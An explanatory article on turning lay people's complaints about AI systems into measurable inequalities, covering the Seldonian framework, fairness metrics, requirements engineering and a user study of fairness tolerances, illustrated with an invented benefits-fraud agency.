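# How non-experts can state limits on AI behavior as measurable inequalities

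## What a measurable limit on an AI system is

A measurable limit on an AI system is a condition on what the system does, written precisely enough that data can show whether the system meets it. Researchers call this a behavioral constraint because it restricts the system's behavior without specifying how to build it. The people who know best what the condition should be are often doctors, regulators, tenants or benefit claimants. They are non-experts only in that they have no training in machine learning or statistics, and most have never had to write the kind of formula an engineer needs. Several fields work on turning such people's conditions into formulas, including preference elicitation (structured ways of getting people to reveal what they want or will tolerate), requirements engineering, research on algorithmic fairness, and regulation.

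Take the prohibition "do not cause more dangerously low blood sugar than the present insulin pump". Many people with type 1 diabetes rely on a bolus calculator, a program in the pump or on a phone that works out how much insulin to inject before a meal. Too large a dose brings on hypoglycemia, blood sugar so low that it can cause confusion, coma or death. Suppose a learning algorithm proposes new settings for one patient's calculator. Call a day bad if dangerously low blood sugar occurred on it. Write p_old for the share of bad days under the present settings and p_new for the share under the new ones, and the prohibition becomes:

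g = p_new − p_old ≤ 0

If 6 days in 100 are bad now and 5 in 100 would be bad under the new settings, g is −0.01 and the new settings are acceptable. If 8 days in 100 would be bad under the new settings, g is +0.02 and the new settings are not acceptable.

The example comes from *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019). Any limit can be written in the same form by moving its threshold to the left-hand side, so "at most 5%" becomes "rate − 0.05 ≤ 0". The direction of the inequality is a convention, and *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) instead uses g ≥ 0 for acceptable behavior.

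### The parts of the inequality

Someone has to choose the event first. A "bad day" is a yes-or-no event, but in their main diabetes experiment Thomas and colleagues used a graded measure. For every minute of the day they took the distance of blood sugar below a target of 108 mg/dL, squared it, and averaged the results. On that measure nine hours at 90 mg/dL, an ordinary reading, weigh as much as one hour at 54, a dangerous one. A doctor who said "dangerously low" may not have meant that. (The researchers offered it as one possible definition and tried others.)

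The next part of the limit is the set of cases it covers, which here are the days of a single patient. This matters because a calculator that is safer on average across a thousand patients can still be worse for one of them.

The comparison can be with an older system, another group of people or a fixed number, and it can be a difference or a ratio. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account by the framework's authors, gives two formulas that a user might type about false-negative rates, meaning how often a model misses the people it should pick out. One requires the rates for men and women to differ by at most 0.1, and the other requires their ratio to stay under 1.1. The ratio limit is stricter. Rates of 1% and 2% pass the difference test because they differ by only 0.01, but they fail the ratio test because their ratio is 2. Since no rate can exceed 1, any model that passes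 the ratio test also passes the difference test.

In the insulin case the threshold is zero, so no increase is allowed. In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams, and required the average prediction errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05 grade points. Ordinary methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of about 0.3 points. A dean can judge whether 0.05 grade points is the right limit. The usual alternative is to add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity the algorithm optimizes. Somebody must then choose the penalty's weight, which has no natural unit and whose effect depends on errors the user has not yet seen. With an inequality, the user states the limit in units they already use, which seems the best argument for writing limits this way.

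The time period is easy to leave out, but without it, "no more bad days" could refer to next week or the next ten years. The last part, δ (delta), is the permitted chance that the procedure passes a system that breaks the limit. It is needed because we can only estimate p_new from a limited number of days, and a dangerous system can look safe by luck.

### The Seldonian framework

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, first built these parts into a general rule for designing learning algorithms. They named it the Seldonian framework after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user states g and δ, and the algorithm must satisfy:

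Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the model the algorithm returns when trained on D. The probability is over the random sampling of the data, because a different sample would have produced a different model, while any given model either breaks the limit or does not. If δ = 0.05 and we trained a model on each of 1,000 new data sets, at most about 50 of those models should break the limit.

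δ is the maximum probability that a run of the algorithm returns a model that breaks the limit. It is separate from any probability in the limit itself, such as the 0.1% in "the model misses at most 0.1% of malignant tumors". The chance that a returned model breaks the limit can be higher than δ. Suppose δ is 0.05 and 900 of 1,000 runs return no model. Fifty of the 100 returned models could break the limit and the guarantee would still hold, because 50 is 5% of all the runs. The guarantee also covers only one run at a time. Over k runs, the chance of at least one bad model can rise to k times δ. For a pump that retrains every month at δ = 0.05, that chance could reach 60% over a year.

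Many algorithms could satisfy the condition. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* describes a basic one, which first splits the data into two parts. A step called candidate selection then uses only the first part to search for the model that performs best at its main job, such as predicting grades, among those likely to pass the later test. Predictions of which models will pass tend to be too optimistic because the search also picks up chance patterns in the data, so the designers double the safety margin at this stage, which they call a hack.

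The safety test then uses the second part of the data, which the search did not use, because a model tends to look better on the data used to choose it. The test computes an upper bound on g, a pessimistic estimate that allows for chance, and the algorithm returns the model only if that bound is zero or below. Poor candidate selection can waste time and make the result less useful, but it does not weaken the guarantee, which depends only on the safety test.

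If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The user's requirements may be impossible to meet together, as is the case for several common definitions of fairness. There may also be too little data for the requested δ, or the search may have stopped too early. The user cannot tell which from the output alone, and Thomas and colleagues list explaining the result to the user as an open problem. "No Solution Found" is also harmless only where something acceptable is already in place, such as the patient's old pump settings. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not suit cases where a new decision must be made regardless.

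Thomas and colleagues tested the approach in 200 simulated trials on one virtual patient, with δ = 0.05. A standard algorithm often chose settings that increased low blood sugar, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never chose such settings. It began to propose changes after about a month of data, and by five months it always proposed one.

The public toolkit that implements the framework supports only "quasi-Seldonian" algorithms, which rely on convenient statistical approximations. The guarantee covers new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the training data. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a Seldonian algorithm can certify the models it returns but cannot regulate a model trained by another algorithm. This is a problem for an organization that buys a finished model, though it could still run just the safety test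 to learn whether the model passes.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the framework to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They trained a "cost model", a network that scores how harmful an answer is, on pairs of answers labeled to show which was more harmful. Here g is the average score minus a tolerance. In 30 trials with a small language model and δ = 0.1, none of the returned models broke the limit, according to the same cost model.

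The limit is no longer in the user's own units, though, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the cost model's fit to the labels unchanged. The team tried tolerances from 0 down to −12, and no patient or regulator could say which is right. The promise also no longer holds if users start sending different kinds of prompts.

### Counting a classifier's errors

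Many limits concern classifiers, models that sort cases into two bins, and most of these limits use four counts. Consider an invented benefits agency that uses a model to flag claims for fraud investigation. In one year it handles 10,000 claims, of which 400 are fraudulent. (Assume for now that someone knows the truth about every claim.) The table of results, known as a confusion matrix, looks like this:

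| Invented agency | Model flags the claim | Model lets the claim through |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claim | 300 true positives | 100 false negatives |
| Honest claim | 480 false positives | 9,120 true negatives |

The false-positive rate is the share of honest claims that the model flags, which is 480 out of 9,600, or 5%. The false-negative rate is the share of fraudulent claims that it misses, which is 100 out of 400, or 25%. The share of flags that are wrong is a separate measure, and here it is 480 out of 780, or about 62%. A claimants' group can therefore be correct in complaining that "most of the people you investigate are innocent", and the agency can be correct in replying that "we flag only 5% of honest claims", because they are citing different measures.

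Even specialists can confuse these terms. In their supplement, Thomas and colleagues set a limit on false negatives in tumor diagnosis, then describe it in the next sentence as a limit on false positives. "Positive" also means whatever outcome the engineer has coded as 1. *Seldonian Toolkit*, a 2023 paper on the software by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, gives an example in which positive means getting a loan. In the toolkit's *Tutorial D*, also about loans, positive means a high credit risk, so the same abbreviation counts the people a bank is likely to turn away.

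### Fairness metrics and the toolkit's formula

A fairness metric compares results like these between groups or between similar individuals. Four come up constantly:

- Demographic parity: the same share of each group gets the favorable outcome.
- Equal opportunity: among people who merit the favorable outcome, the same share of each group gets it.
- Equalized odds: the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate each match across groups.
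- Counterfactual fairness: the decision about a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another group.

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro introduced the second and third in 2016, and Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva introduced the last, counterfactual fairness, in 2017. The first three need only the four counts for each group. Counterfactual fairness also needs a causal model of how group membership affects a person's other attributes, which can't be derived from those counts.

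In the toolkit's graphical interface, a user builds such a limit by dragging blocks into a line. Hoag and colleagues give this string for equal approval rates:

abs((PR | [Male]) − (PR | [Female])) − 0.15 ≤ 0

PR is the positive rate, here the share of applicants whom the model approves. The upright bar works as a filter, so "PR | [Male]" is the approval rate among men. The line subtracts the approval rate for women from the rate for men, drops any minus sign, subtracts 0.15, and requires the result to be no greater than zero. The two approval rates must therefore be within 15 percentage points of each other. Rates of 60% and 50% pass, while rates of 70% and 50% fail. The user also enters δ, using a value of 0.001 to request 99.9% confidence. The interface has no block for a time period, so the period is whatever the uploaded data cover.

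The same string can be applied to the invented agency. Suppose 2,000 of its claims come from people who file in a second language. Of these, 100 are fraudulent and the model catches 75, but it also flags 190 of the 1,900 honest ones. Among the other 8,000 claims, it catches 225 of 300 frauds and flags 290 of 7,700 honest claims. The overall flag rates are about 13% and 6%. The gap of 7 points is well within the limit of 15, even though the model flags one group about twice as often as the other. A tolerance that might be sensible for loans barely constrains the model when the event being measured is rare.

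The result of an equal opportunity test depends on which outcome is coded as "positive". If it is avoiding a flag, which is the favorable outcome for a claimant, the test shows a gap: honest second-language claimants avoid a flag 90% of the time, compared with 96% for everyone else. If an engineer instead codes a flag as "positive", the test compares how often the model flags dishonest claimants. That rate is 75% in both groups, so the model looks perfectly fair by this test.

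### Who supplies what

In this framework, the non-expert supplies g, its threshold, and δ, which together state what counts as harm and how much of it is tolerable. The engineer supplies the estimator, which calculates an estimate of g from records, and the algorithm that searches and tests. The non-expert never has to know which settings are dangerous. In the diabetes case, a doctor could mark past days as bad or not, and the estimator and algorithm would work from those marks.

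This division is sensible in principle, but Thomas and colleagues did not test whether non-experts can do their half well. They argue from the design that the user's job is easier, and they list better interfaces for less experienced users as future work. They also acknowledge that the framework does not deal with harms the user never thought of. Hoag and colleagues add that some harms are hard to express as formulas at all. For example, a chess robot once broke a child's finger, and a non-expert would struggle to write an expression that forbids this.

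There is no known user study of the Seldonian interface, though one from 2025 or 2026 may exist. The only user feedback that Hoag and colleagues mention comes from six groups of computer science graduate students. The later papers listed on the toolkit's home page, *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, cover technical topics such as changing environments, corrupted data and machine-checked proofs. The page also lists training and evaluating a model without programming as a feature for future releases.

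Such a study would be useful. To follow the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Interface GUI documentation*, a user must copy code from GitHub, start a server from the command line, upload a data file and fill in details about its columns before dragging any blocks. The user must then enter a value for δ, which the instructions call "the confidence level". A doctor who wants to be 95% sure and takes that phrase literally will type 0.95, which permits a 95% chance of failure.

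## Turning a complaint into something that can be counted

The Seldonian toolkit's interface is useful once a person knows which rate to limit, but most people start with only a complaint. Suppose residents of district A, one of the areas where the invented benefits agency works, tell the agency that its fraud model "must not keep accusing honest people here". Nobody can test that sentence as it stands, because it doesn't specify what counts as an accusation, who counts as honest, how often "keep accusing" means, or whether "here" means "more than in other places".

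Getting from such a sentence to a measurement takes six steps:

1. Write down the complaint in the words of the people who made it.
2. Ask them for cases that would count and cases that would not.
3. Name the event to count.
4. Choose the denominator, the group of cases or people out of which to count it.
5. Choose the comparison, such as another district, last year or a fixed number.
6. Write down the measurement, including the records it uses and the period it covers.

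The threshold can wait, because people who haven't settled what to count can't sensibly say how much of it is too much.

### From the complaint to an event

The first step matters because each later step replaces some of the original words, and somebody will eventually have to check the result against them. Volere, a set of techniques by the requirements consultants Suzanne and James Robertson, has a card for this purpose. In their *Atomic Requirements* (2009), the card has spaces for a one-sentence description, the name of the person who raised the requirement, the reason it matters, and the measurement that will decide whether a system meets it. The reason can change what gets counted. If the residents say that fraud letters frighten people into giving up benefits they have a right to, the agency should count letters, and probably shouldn't count flags that a caseworker dismisses without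 writing to anyone.

Engineers also have lists of suspicious wording. *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016) takes one from the international standard for requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018). The list includes subjective terms such as "user friendly", loose ones such as "almost always", and negative statements, which can leave open what the system should do instead. The residents' complaint is a negative statement with a loose word. People whom a system has treated badly will usually describe it this way, so the list is more useful for finding words to ask about than for rejecting complaints.

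The next step is to ask the residents about specific cases, including awkward ones. The cases here are invented, like the agency. A caseworker sees nothing wrong with a flagged claim and closes it the same day, and the claimant never hears about it. A man forgets to report two weeks of work, gets a fraud letter and repays the money. A woman gets three letters in a year and clears her name each time. Another man did commit fraud, but the agency stopped his rent money for four months before anyone opened his file.

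Suppose the residents say they meant only the second and third cases. The event is then "the agency sends a fraud letter to someone who did not set out to deceive it". The residents may also object to the four-month delay, but that is a separate complaint and needs its own card.

Even professionals may need to work through cases to find out what their criteria are. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian project to predict financial distress. An audit office already had assessment criteria, but working with the AI model's output exposed inconsistencies in them, and the office refined them. For another project, the researchers visited schools and tutoring centers to see how teachers awarded marks, because some of the teachers' standards were unwritten habits of judgment.

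### Three denominators for the same flags

Assume again that someone knows whether each claim is fraudulent, and also that every flag leads to a letter. In a later year, the invented agency again handles 10,000 claims, of which 280 are fraudulent.

| Invented agency, later year | District A | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 180 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 80 | 144 |
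| Honest claims flagged | 45 | 441 |
| Share of honest claims flagged (false-positive rate) | 5% | 5% |
| Share of all claims flagged | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| Honest share of flagged claims | 36% | 75% |

An honest person who wonders "how likely am I to get a letter?" is asking about the false-positive rate. It is 5% both in district A (45 out of 900) and elsewhere (441 out of 8,820), so by this measure the agency treats honest people in the two areas alike.

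Someone who feels the agency is picking on district A will look at how many letters arrive there. The model flags 125 of the 1,000 claims there and 585 of the 9,000 elsewhere, so a claim from district A is almost twice as likely to bring a letter.

The third count is the share of letters that went to honest people, which is 45 out of 125 in district A and 441 out of 585 elsewhere. By this count, it is people outside district A who have a grievance, because about three in four letters there are mistaken.

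All three counts are fair readings of "accusing honest people here", and the model passes on one, fails on another and favors the district on the third. Because fraud is five times as common in district A (10% of claims against 2%), no model that ever flags an honest claim can equalize all three, so somebody has to choose among them. The first count fits the residents' words best, because they spoke of honest people and didn't mention the district's total number of letters.

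They didn't mention other districts either. Engineers who know the standard fairness metrics will tend to supply a comparison between groups, which may be the wrong comparison. If the false-positive rate doubled to 10% everywhere, the two areas would still be equal, but 90 honest claims in district A would lead to letters instead of 45. Residents who only want fewer false accusations need a comparison with last year or with a fixed number.

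If they do want a comparison with other districts, it matters whether the limit applies in one direction or both. The toolkit's example for loans ignores the sign of the difference, so a large gap fails whichever group it favors. Applied to the third count, that formula would also fail a model that favored district A by too much.

### What "keep" means

None of the three counts shows whether the same person is flagged more than once. The 45 flags in district A are 45 accusations, but they may concern fewer than 45 people. Suppose claimants must renew every quarter, so the 900 honest claims come from 225 people who each file four times.

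If the model's mistakes fell at random, each claim would have a 5% chance of being flagged. A person with four claims would have about an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of getting no flags and about a 1.4% chance of getting two or more. Roughly 42 people would get at least one letter, and about three of them would get more than one.

A model's mistakes are rarely random, though. It gets much the same facts about a person every quarter, and whatever made a claim look suspicious in January is probably still there in April. In the extreme case, it flags the same 11 people all four times and one other person once. That also makes 45 flags and a false-positive rate of 5%, but 11 people get a fraud letter every quarter, which seems much closer to what "keep accusing" describes. To tell the two cases apart, the agency has to count the people who get at least two letters in a year instead of counting claims.

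### Writing the measurement

The Robertsons call the measurement on their card a fit criterion. It must let people test, without relying on anyone's opinion, whether a solution fits the original requirement. O'Reilly's *Fit Criteria and Rationale*, a chapter from the Robertsons' book, gives the example of ordering a rope. If the requirement is for a rope "of a suitable size", nobody can show that a supplier got it wrong, but it is easy to check whether a rope is 2 centimeters thick and 2 meters long.

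On the worked card in *Atomic Requirements*, a chief librarian wants the system to identify all "outstanding" books on loan to a borrower. "Outstanding" could mean every book the borrower has at home, but the reason on the card mentions overdue books, and the fit criterion counts loans whose expiry date is today or earlier. That includes books due today, a case the librarian may never have considered. A non-expert can read the criterion and object to it.

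Tom Gilb, a consultant who has promoted numerical requirements for decades, splits the measurement into more parts. *How to Quantify Quality* (Gilb, 2005) separates the scale, which defines what to measure and in what units, from the meter, which is the practical way to measure a system on that scale. Gilb then sets levels on the scale, including a "goal" to aim for and a "fail" level that marks what is unacceptable. The fail level corresponds to the threshold in a measurable inequality.

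Gilb's main example is "environmentally friendly". After two attempts, his scale becomes the percentage destruction or reduction of a defined thing, in a defined place, over a defined period, as caused by defined environmental changes. The user must fill in each part marked "defined". For water in Eritrea by the end of the next year, he sets the fail level at 0%, meaning that things must not get worse. His meter is a rough mixture of scientific data, opinion surveys and "admitted intuitive guesses". Gilb accepts this because he thinks a number helps people communicate even before they can measure it, but a limit that has to pass a statistical test can't rely on guesses.

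Another of his examples shows how easily a scale can point the wrong way. It measures the percentage of delivered goods that customers return for repair or replacement, with failure at 40% or less and a goal of 50% or more. As written, a supplier meets the goal only if customers return at least half of its goods.

Applied to the repeated letters in district A, Gilb's parts might look like this (the levels are invented):

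- Scale: of the people in a defined place who made at least two honest claims in a defined period, the percentage who received two or more fraud letters in that period.
- Meter: the agency's record of letters, matched to the outcomes of its investigations, with outsiders rereading a sample of the files.
- Fail, for district A over a calendar year: more than 2%.
- Goal, for the same place and period: less than 1%.

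As an inequality, this is g = share − 0.02 ≤ 0. The model that makes random mistakes passes, at about 1.4%, and the model that pursues the same 11 people fails, at 4.9%. A NASA requirements checklist suggests asking what the worst result would be if someone doubled or tripled a tolerance. Here the 2% limit allows four people out of 225. Tripling it would allow 13, so the second model would pass.

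*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) criticizes some textbook fit criteria as vague because they specify a percentage of a set of cases that has no boundary. Naming the district and the year avoids that problem here.

Standard 29148 requires each requirement to be verifiable, which is looser than requiring a fit criterion. *ImReq* (2026), a tool that checks the wording of requirements, summarizes "verifiable" as meaning that a requirement can be confirmed by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test. *UOOR* (2025) points out that the standard offers little guidance on how to achieve this, beyond saying that it helps if the requirement is measurable. *ImReq* treats verifiability as a quality that a reader can judge from the sentence itself. It does not list feasibility among such qualities, and even a perfectly written limit may be impossible for any system to meet.

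### How often practitioners do this

Software companies have long had these methods but often don't use them. The relevant research is about quality requirements, which many engineers call "non-functional" requirements. These concern how well a system works, such as how fast, reliable or fair it is.

In *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) say that non-functional requirements are usually worded vaguely and lack quantitative measures. They classified 530 of these requirements from 11 industrial specifications and concluded that most describe what a system does, so engineers could handle them much like ordinary functions. An earlier interview study, summarized in *On the Distinction of Functional and Quality Requirements in Practice* (2016), also found that companies often don't quantify these requirements and then have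 trouble testing them.

*Tailoring Stakeholder Interests to Task-Oriented Functional Requirements* (2022) asked experts how precisely their companies quantify five kinds of requirement. The companies quantified security and maintainability most precisely, and most did not specify reliability at all. One reason for such gaps may be that people take quality for granted. In *Quality Requirements in Industrial Practice* (Berntsson Svensson et al., 2011), a study of eleven companies, several interviewees said they assume quality requirements and so don't actively look for them. The same interviewees ranked usability as the most important quality, which is among the hardest to quantify.

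Experience seems to make practitioners less pessimistic. In *Views on Quality Requirements in Academia and Practice*, Vogelsang, Eckhardt and colleagues (2020) asked practitioners whether they agreed with 21 claims from the research literature and kept 103 sets of answers. Those with more than three years' experience were much more inclined to reject the claim that testing quality requirements is impossible. Those whose companies document these requirements were more inclined to disagree that the descriptions are too vague. The size of these effects is very uncertain because the sample is small and spread over many kinds of company.

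Machine learning adds further difficulties. The ten practitioners in *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (2021) found fairness and explainability hard to measure and lacked a baseline for comparison. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff wrote in *Non-functional requirements for machine learning* (2023) that understanding of how to define and measure such requirements was still lacking. Nearly all of this evidence is practitioners' accounts and opinions, so it supports the claim that these requirements often go unquantified, but not any particular percentage.

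Teams that build systems on language models may increasingly write requirements directly as test sets, scoring rubrics and threshold policies, according to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026). Such requirements are measurable from the start, but a patient or tenant who wants to influence them now needs a say in the rubric.

Vague qualities can become numbers that people accept. *Human-Centred Requirements Engineering for Critical Systems* (2025), which turns guidelines for disaster-warning apps into requirements, cites the web accessibility standard WCAG 2.2 as a model. To make text readable, WCAG 2.2 requires, among other things, a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background.

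### The gap between the concept and the count

The contrast ratio is a proxy, a countable stand-in for something that nobody can observe directly. Nearly everything in the benefits case is also a proxy. The agency can't observe whether a claimant meant to deceive it, and has only an investigator's entry of "fraud" or "no fraud".

Social scientists have studied this problem for decades, and Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied their methods to algorithmic systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Jacobs and Wallach call the unobservable thing a construct. A measure of it should be reliable, so that two investigators who read the same file reach the same verdict. It should also have construct validity, meaning that it captures the intended construct. They break validity into several questions, each a matter of degree.

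A measure has content validity if it covers every part of the construct. The false-positive rate lacks it here because it leaves out repetition. Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. If the agency's count of false accusations falls while successful appeals and visits to the local advice center rise, something is wrong with the count.

Consequential validity concerns what happens once people start to use the measure. Suppose that 15 of the 45 honest claims flagged in district A contained innocent mistakes, like that of the man who forgot two weeks of work. If investigators record all 15 as fraud, the measured false-positive rate drops from 5% to about 3.4%, and the honest share of flagged claims drops from 36% to 24%, even though the same number of letters has gone out. An agency under pressure to meet a limit on false positives has a reason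 to record cases this way and may do so without noticing, so the meter above includes outsiders who reread files.

Some gaps in the records matter less than others. The agency doesn't investigate claims that the model doesn't flag, so it might treat them all as honest. In district A, that would add 20 undetected frauds to the 900 honest claims and lower the false-positive rate only from 5% to 4.9%. But the same assumption would make a limit on missed fraud useless, because the agency would always count zero missed frauds.

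In a 2025 position paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach and a larger group of colleagues extended the argument to language models and similar systems. They distinguish four levels: the broad idea with all its competing meanings, an explicit definition, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. They argue that evaluators tend to jump from the broad idea straight to an instrument, so nobody can tell whether a dispute is about the definition or the test. People without technical training can contribute most to the definition, as the residents did when they sorted four cases into "counts" and "doesn't count", which required no statistics.

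Xu and colleagues say that the density of specialist terms in a paragraph indicates how well a student understands a concept, and they class this among the judgments that are hard to capture. Counting the terms would be easy, but a student who knew about the count could use many of them without understanding any.

### When to stop

The injury in the chess robot case, a seven-year-old's broken finger, is easy to count, and everyone would agree on a limit of zero. But the count stays at zero until a child gets hurt, so the engineer can't use it to prevent the first injury. The engineer could instead count an event that precedes injury, such as the arm moving while a hand is over the board. That can be measured without hurting anyone, but somebody has to think of it first, and it covers only one way a robot can injure a child. Hoag and colleagues believe users should be able to mark such behavior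 as undesirable even without a formula.

The effort required is another reason to stop. Martin Glinz, a requirements researcher at the University of Zurich, disputes the rule that every quality requirement needs a number. In *A Risk-Based, Value-Oriented Approach to Quality Requirements* (2008), he notes that quantifying "user friendly" under the international standard of the time meant setting values for 28 measures. The 28 did not include the most informative measure for a parcel-tracking website, the share of tracking attempts that fail or that users abandon. Choosing a few of the 28 can be worse than choosing none, because developers work on the chosen measures and neglect the rest.

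Other objections are to using the model at all. Some residents may think that the agency has no business scoring poor people for suspicion, or that nobody should lose rent money on a computer's advice. A simple way to find out is to ask whether they would accept the model if it wrongly accused one honest person in a million. If they still say no, no threshold will resolve their objection, and it should go, in their own words, to whoever decides whether the agency uses the model.

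Turning a complaint into a number risks losing such objections. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that supposedly objective risk reflects human choices about what to name and measure, and that treating risk as a technical problem favors technical fixes over rights, accountability and remedy. An honest claimant may care most about how to appeal or whether the agency will apologize, which a false-positive rate of 5% does not measure.

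Leaving the complaint in words also has a disadvantage, which in a case like this one affects mostly the residents. Glinz notes that without a number, developers and customers can disagree about whether a system meets a requirement, with no criterion for deciding who is right. He would leave a requirement in words when the client trusts the supplier from long experience, or settle it by example when both sides would generalize from the example in the same way. Benefit claimants have no such relationship with an agency that sends them fraud letters. Glinz reserves full quantification for requirements where failure would do serious damage and an important stakeholder is likely to be dissatisfied. An agency applying that test might rank claimants as minor stakeholders because they neither buy nor choose the model, even though they are the ones who get the letters.

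Without an agreed measure, the agency can also pick whichever count suits it after seeing the results. In district A, it would have two favorable counts to choose from. If it has already accepted the limit on repeated letters, it can't answer the next complaint by pointing out that the false-positive rates are equal.

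## Asking people to choose fairness measures and tolerances

The residents of district A settled on a count by sorting cases, without seeing a list of standard metrics. An organizer could instead explain the standard metrics to people, then ask which one they want and how large a gap they would accept. The engineer then doesn't have to invent a measure and can put the answers directly into an inequality. But people have to understand the metrics and interpret a number such as "5%" the same way the engineer does.

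### The credit-rating study

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, recruited 30 people with no training in AI and sat with each for nearly two hours. The participants stood in for people who might apply for a loan. They examined a simple model that rated applicants as good or bad credit risks from 20 facts, or "features", such as age, savings and the purpose of the loan. The data came from 1,000 German credit records that fairness researchers often use. The model rated 76% of the 200 applicants in the test set correctly.

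Participants first chose and ranked the features on which the model should not discriminate. For each feature, they then chose a metric and a tolerance from 0% to 100%, and at the end they could change their ranking. They could pick one of eight ready-made metrics or describe their own. Most of the popular choices were metrics introduced earlier, such as equal opportunity. Two other popular choices were conditional statistical parity, which compares approval rates only among people who are alike in some other respect, such as length of employment, and consistency, which measures whether similar applicants get the same result.

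The analysis covers 26 of the 30 people. They chose 6.15 features each on average, whereas experts working with these data often protect only age, gender and foreign-worker status. Those three got at least 20 votes each, but 15 people also chose whether the applicant had registered a telephone number, and 12 chose the number of dependents. Loan size was the only feature nobody chose. Ten people changed their priorities after working with the metrics.

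The 26 participants produced 128 pairs of a feature and a metric. They chose an average of 6.15 features each, or about 160 in total, so about a fifth of their choices never got a metric. Counterfactual fairness was the most popular metric, with 31 pairs, followed by custom metrics with 28 and equal opportunity with 20. Nobody chose demographic parity, one of the metrics experts use most. Twenty people used different metrics for different features, and the other six used the same one throughout, as experts often do.

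The tolerances were low. For the leading pairs, the averages were:

| Feature | Metric | People | Mean tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Counterfactual fairness | 5 | 6.00% |
| Telephone | Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 4.75% |
| Dependents | Conditional statistical parity | 3 | 3.50% |
| Foreign worker | Equalized odds | 5 | 3.20% |

Experts commonly allow 10% or 20%, so Luo and colleagues conclude that lay people expect more fairness than experts do. But these averages come from very few people, who disagreed widely. The six answers behind the 4.75% average for telephones were 0%, 0.5%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 10%, so two of the six people chose a limit that experts commonly use.

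### People who judged the inputs

The researchers excluded four people because these participants judged the model's inputs instead of its outputs. The four thought a fair model would rate applicants on whether they could afford the loan, so they chose features the model should use, such as loan size and checking account balance. The researchers also removed some answers from three others, who wanted the model not to use features such as gender or telephone.

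Excluding them makes sense in a study of outcomes, but the results then omit at least part of the views of 7 of the 30 people. The benefits agency couldn't leave out parts of its claimants' views like this, and it wouldn't need to, because anyone with access to the model can check a rule about inputs by reading the list of features.

The exclusion is also odd given how the prototype calculated counterfactual fairness. It changed one feature in an applicant's record, kept the rest the same, and checked whether the rating changed. A model that isn't given the applicant's gender passes this test perfectly, so leaving the feature out, as three people asked, is the easiest way to satisfy the metric participants chose most often. It wouldn't necessarily satisfy the full version of counterfactual fairness, which needs a causal model. The model could also still treat men and women differently through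 other features related to gender.

### What a 5% tolerance means

The researcher explained to each participant that 0% meant accepting only a perfectly fair result, and that a higher percentage meant living with more unfairness. This scale was the same for every metric, but the metrics count different things. A tolerance of 5% would allow each of the following:

- Equal opportunity for gender: the model gives a good rating to 90% of creditworthy men and 85% of creditworthy women.
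- Counterfactual fairness for gender: changing the recorded gender changes the rating of 10 of the 200 test applicants.
- Consistency: a quarter of applicants have one person among their five closest matches who got the opposite rating, and the rest match all five.

Some participants seem to have expressed a general attitude instead of setting a limit for each measure. One person used three different metrics for five features and set every tolerance at 10%. Another set all six of their tolerances at 0.5%. There is no reason to think that the same percentage gap is equally unfair on different metrics. It is also unclear whether 200 applicants are enough to test such small tolerances.

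Luo and colleagues acknowledge that tolerances may not be comparable across metrics, and suggest putting all metrics on a scale from 0 to 1. But the three metrics above already run from 0 to 1, so rescaling wouldn't help. It would probably be better to ask about numbers of people, for example "how many of these 200 applicants could get a different rating because of their gender before you would call the model unfair?"

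The comparison with experts has a similar problem. The experts' 20% comes from a rule that one group's rate of favorable outcomes should be at least 80% of another's. This rule limits a ratio, and it applies to demographic parity, which none of the participants chose. If 80% of men get a good rating, the rule allows the rate for women to fall to 64%, a gap of 16 percentage points. A limit of 3 percentage points is much stricter, so the participants were probably stricter than experts about credit ratings, where most applicants get the favorable result. For a rare outcome, the ratio could be the stricter limit, as it was for the false-negative rates of 1% and 2% earlier.

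The researchers also describe no display showing participants how a tighter limit would affect the model's accuracy or its other scores. Participants could look at the model's current score on a metric before they named a tolerance. Before the final ranking, the researcher mentioned that metrics can conflict, but charts of such trade-offs appear only among the suggestions for future tools. Thirteen people left some room for unfairness anyway, and some of them considered what was practical. Still, participants chose tolerances such as 3% when a stricter limit appeared to have no drawback.

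In the invented benefits agency's first year, the model flagged 10% of honest second-language claims and just under 4% of other honest claims, a gap of about 6 points. Suppose claimants ask for a gap of at most 3 points, and the agency meets this limit by requiring stronger evidence before it flags a second-language claim. The number of honest second-language claims flagged falls from 190 to 125, but the number of frauds caught among second-language claims also falls, from 75 to 60 out of 100. The agency still catches 75% of fraud among other claims, so the two groups' detection rates are no longer equal. Claimants might still want the 3-point limit, but they should see these numbers before they decide.

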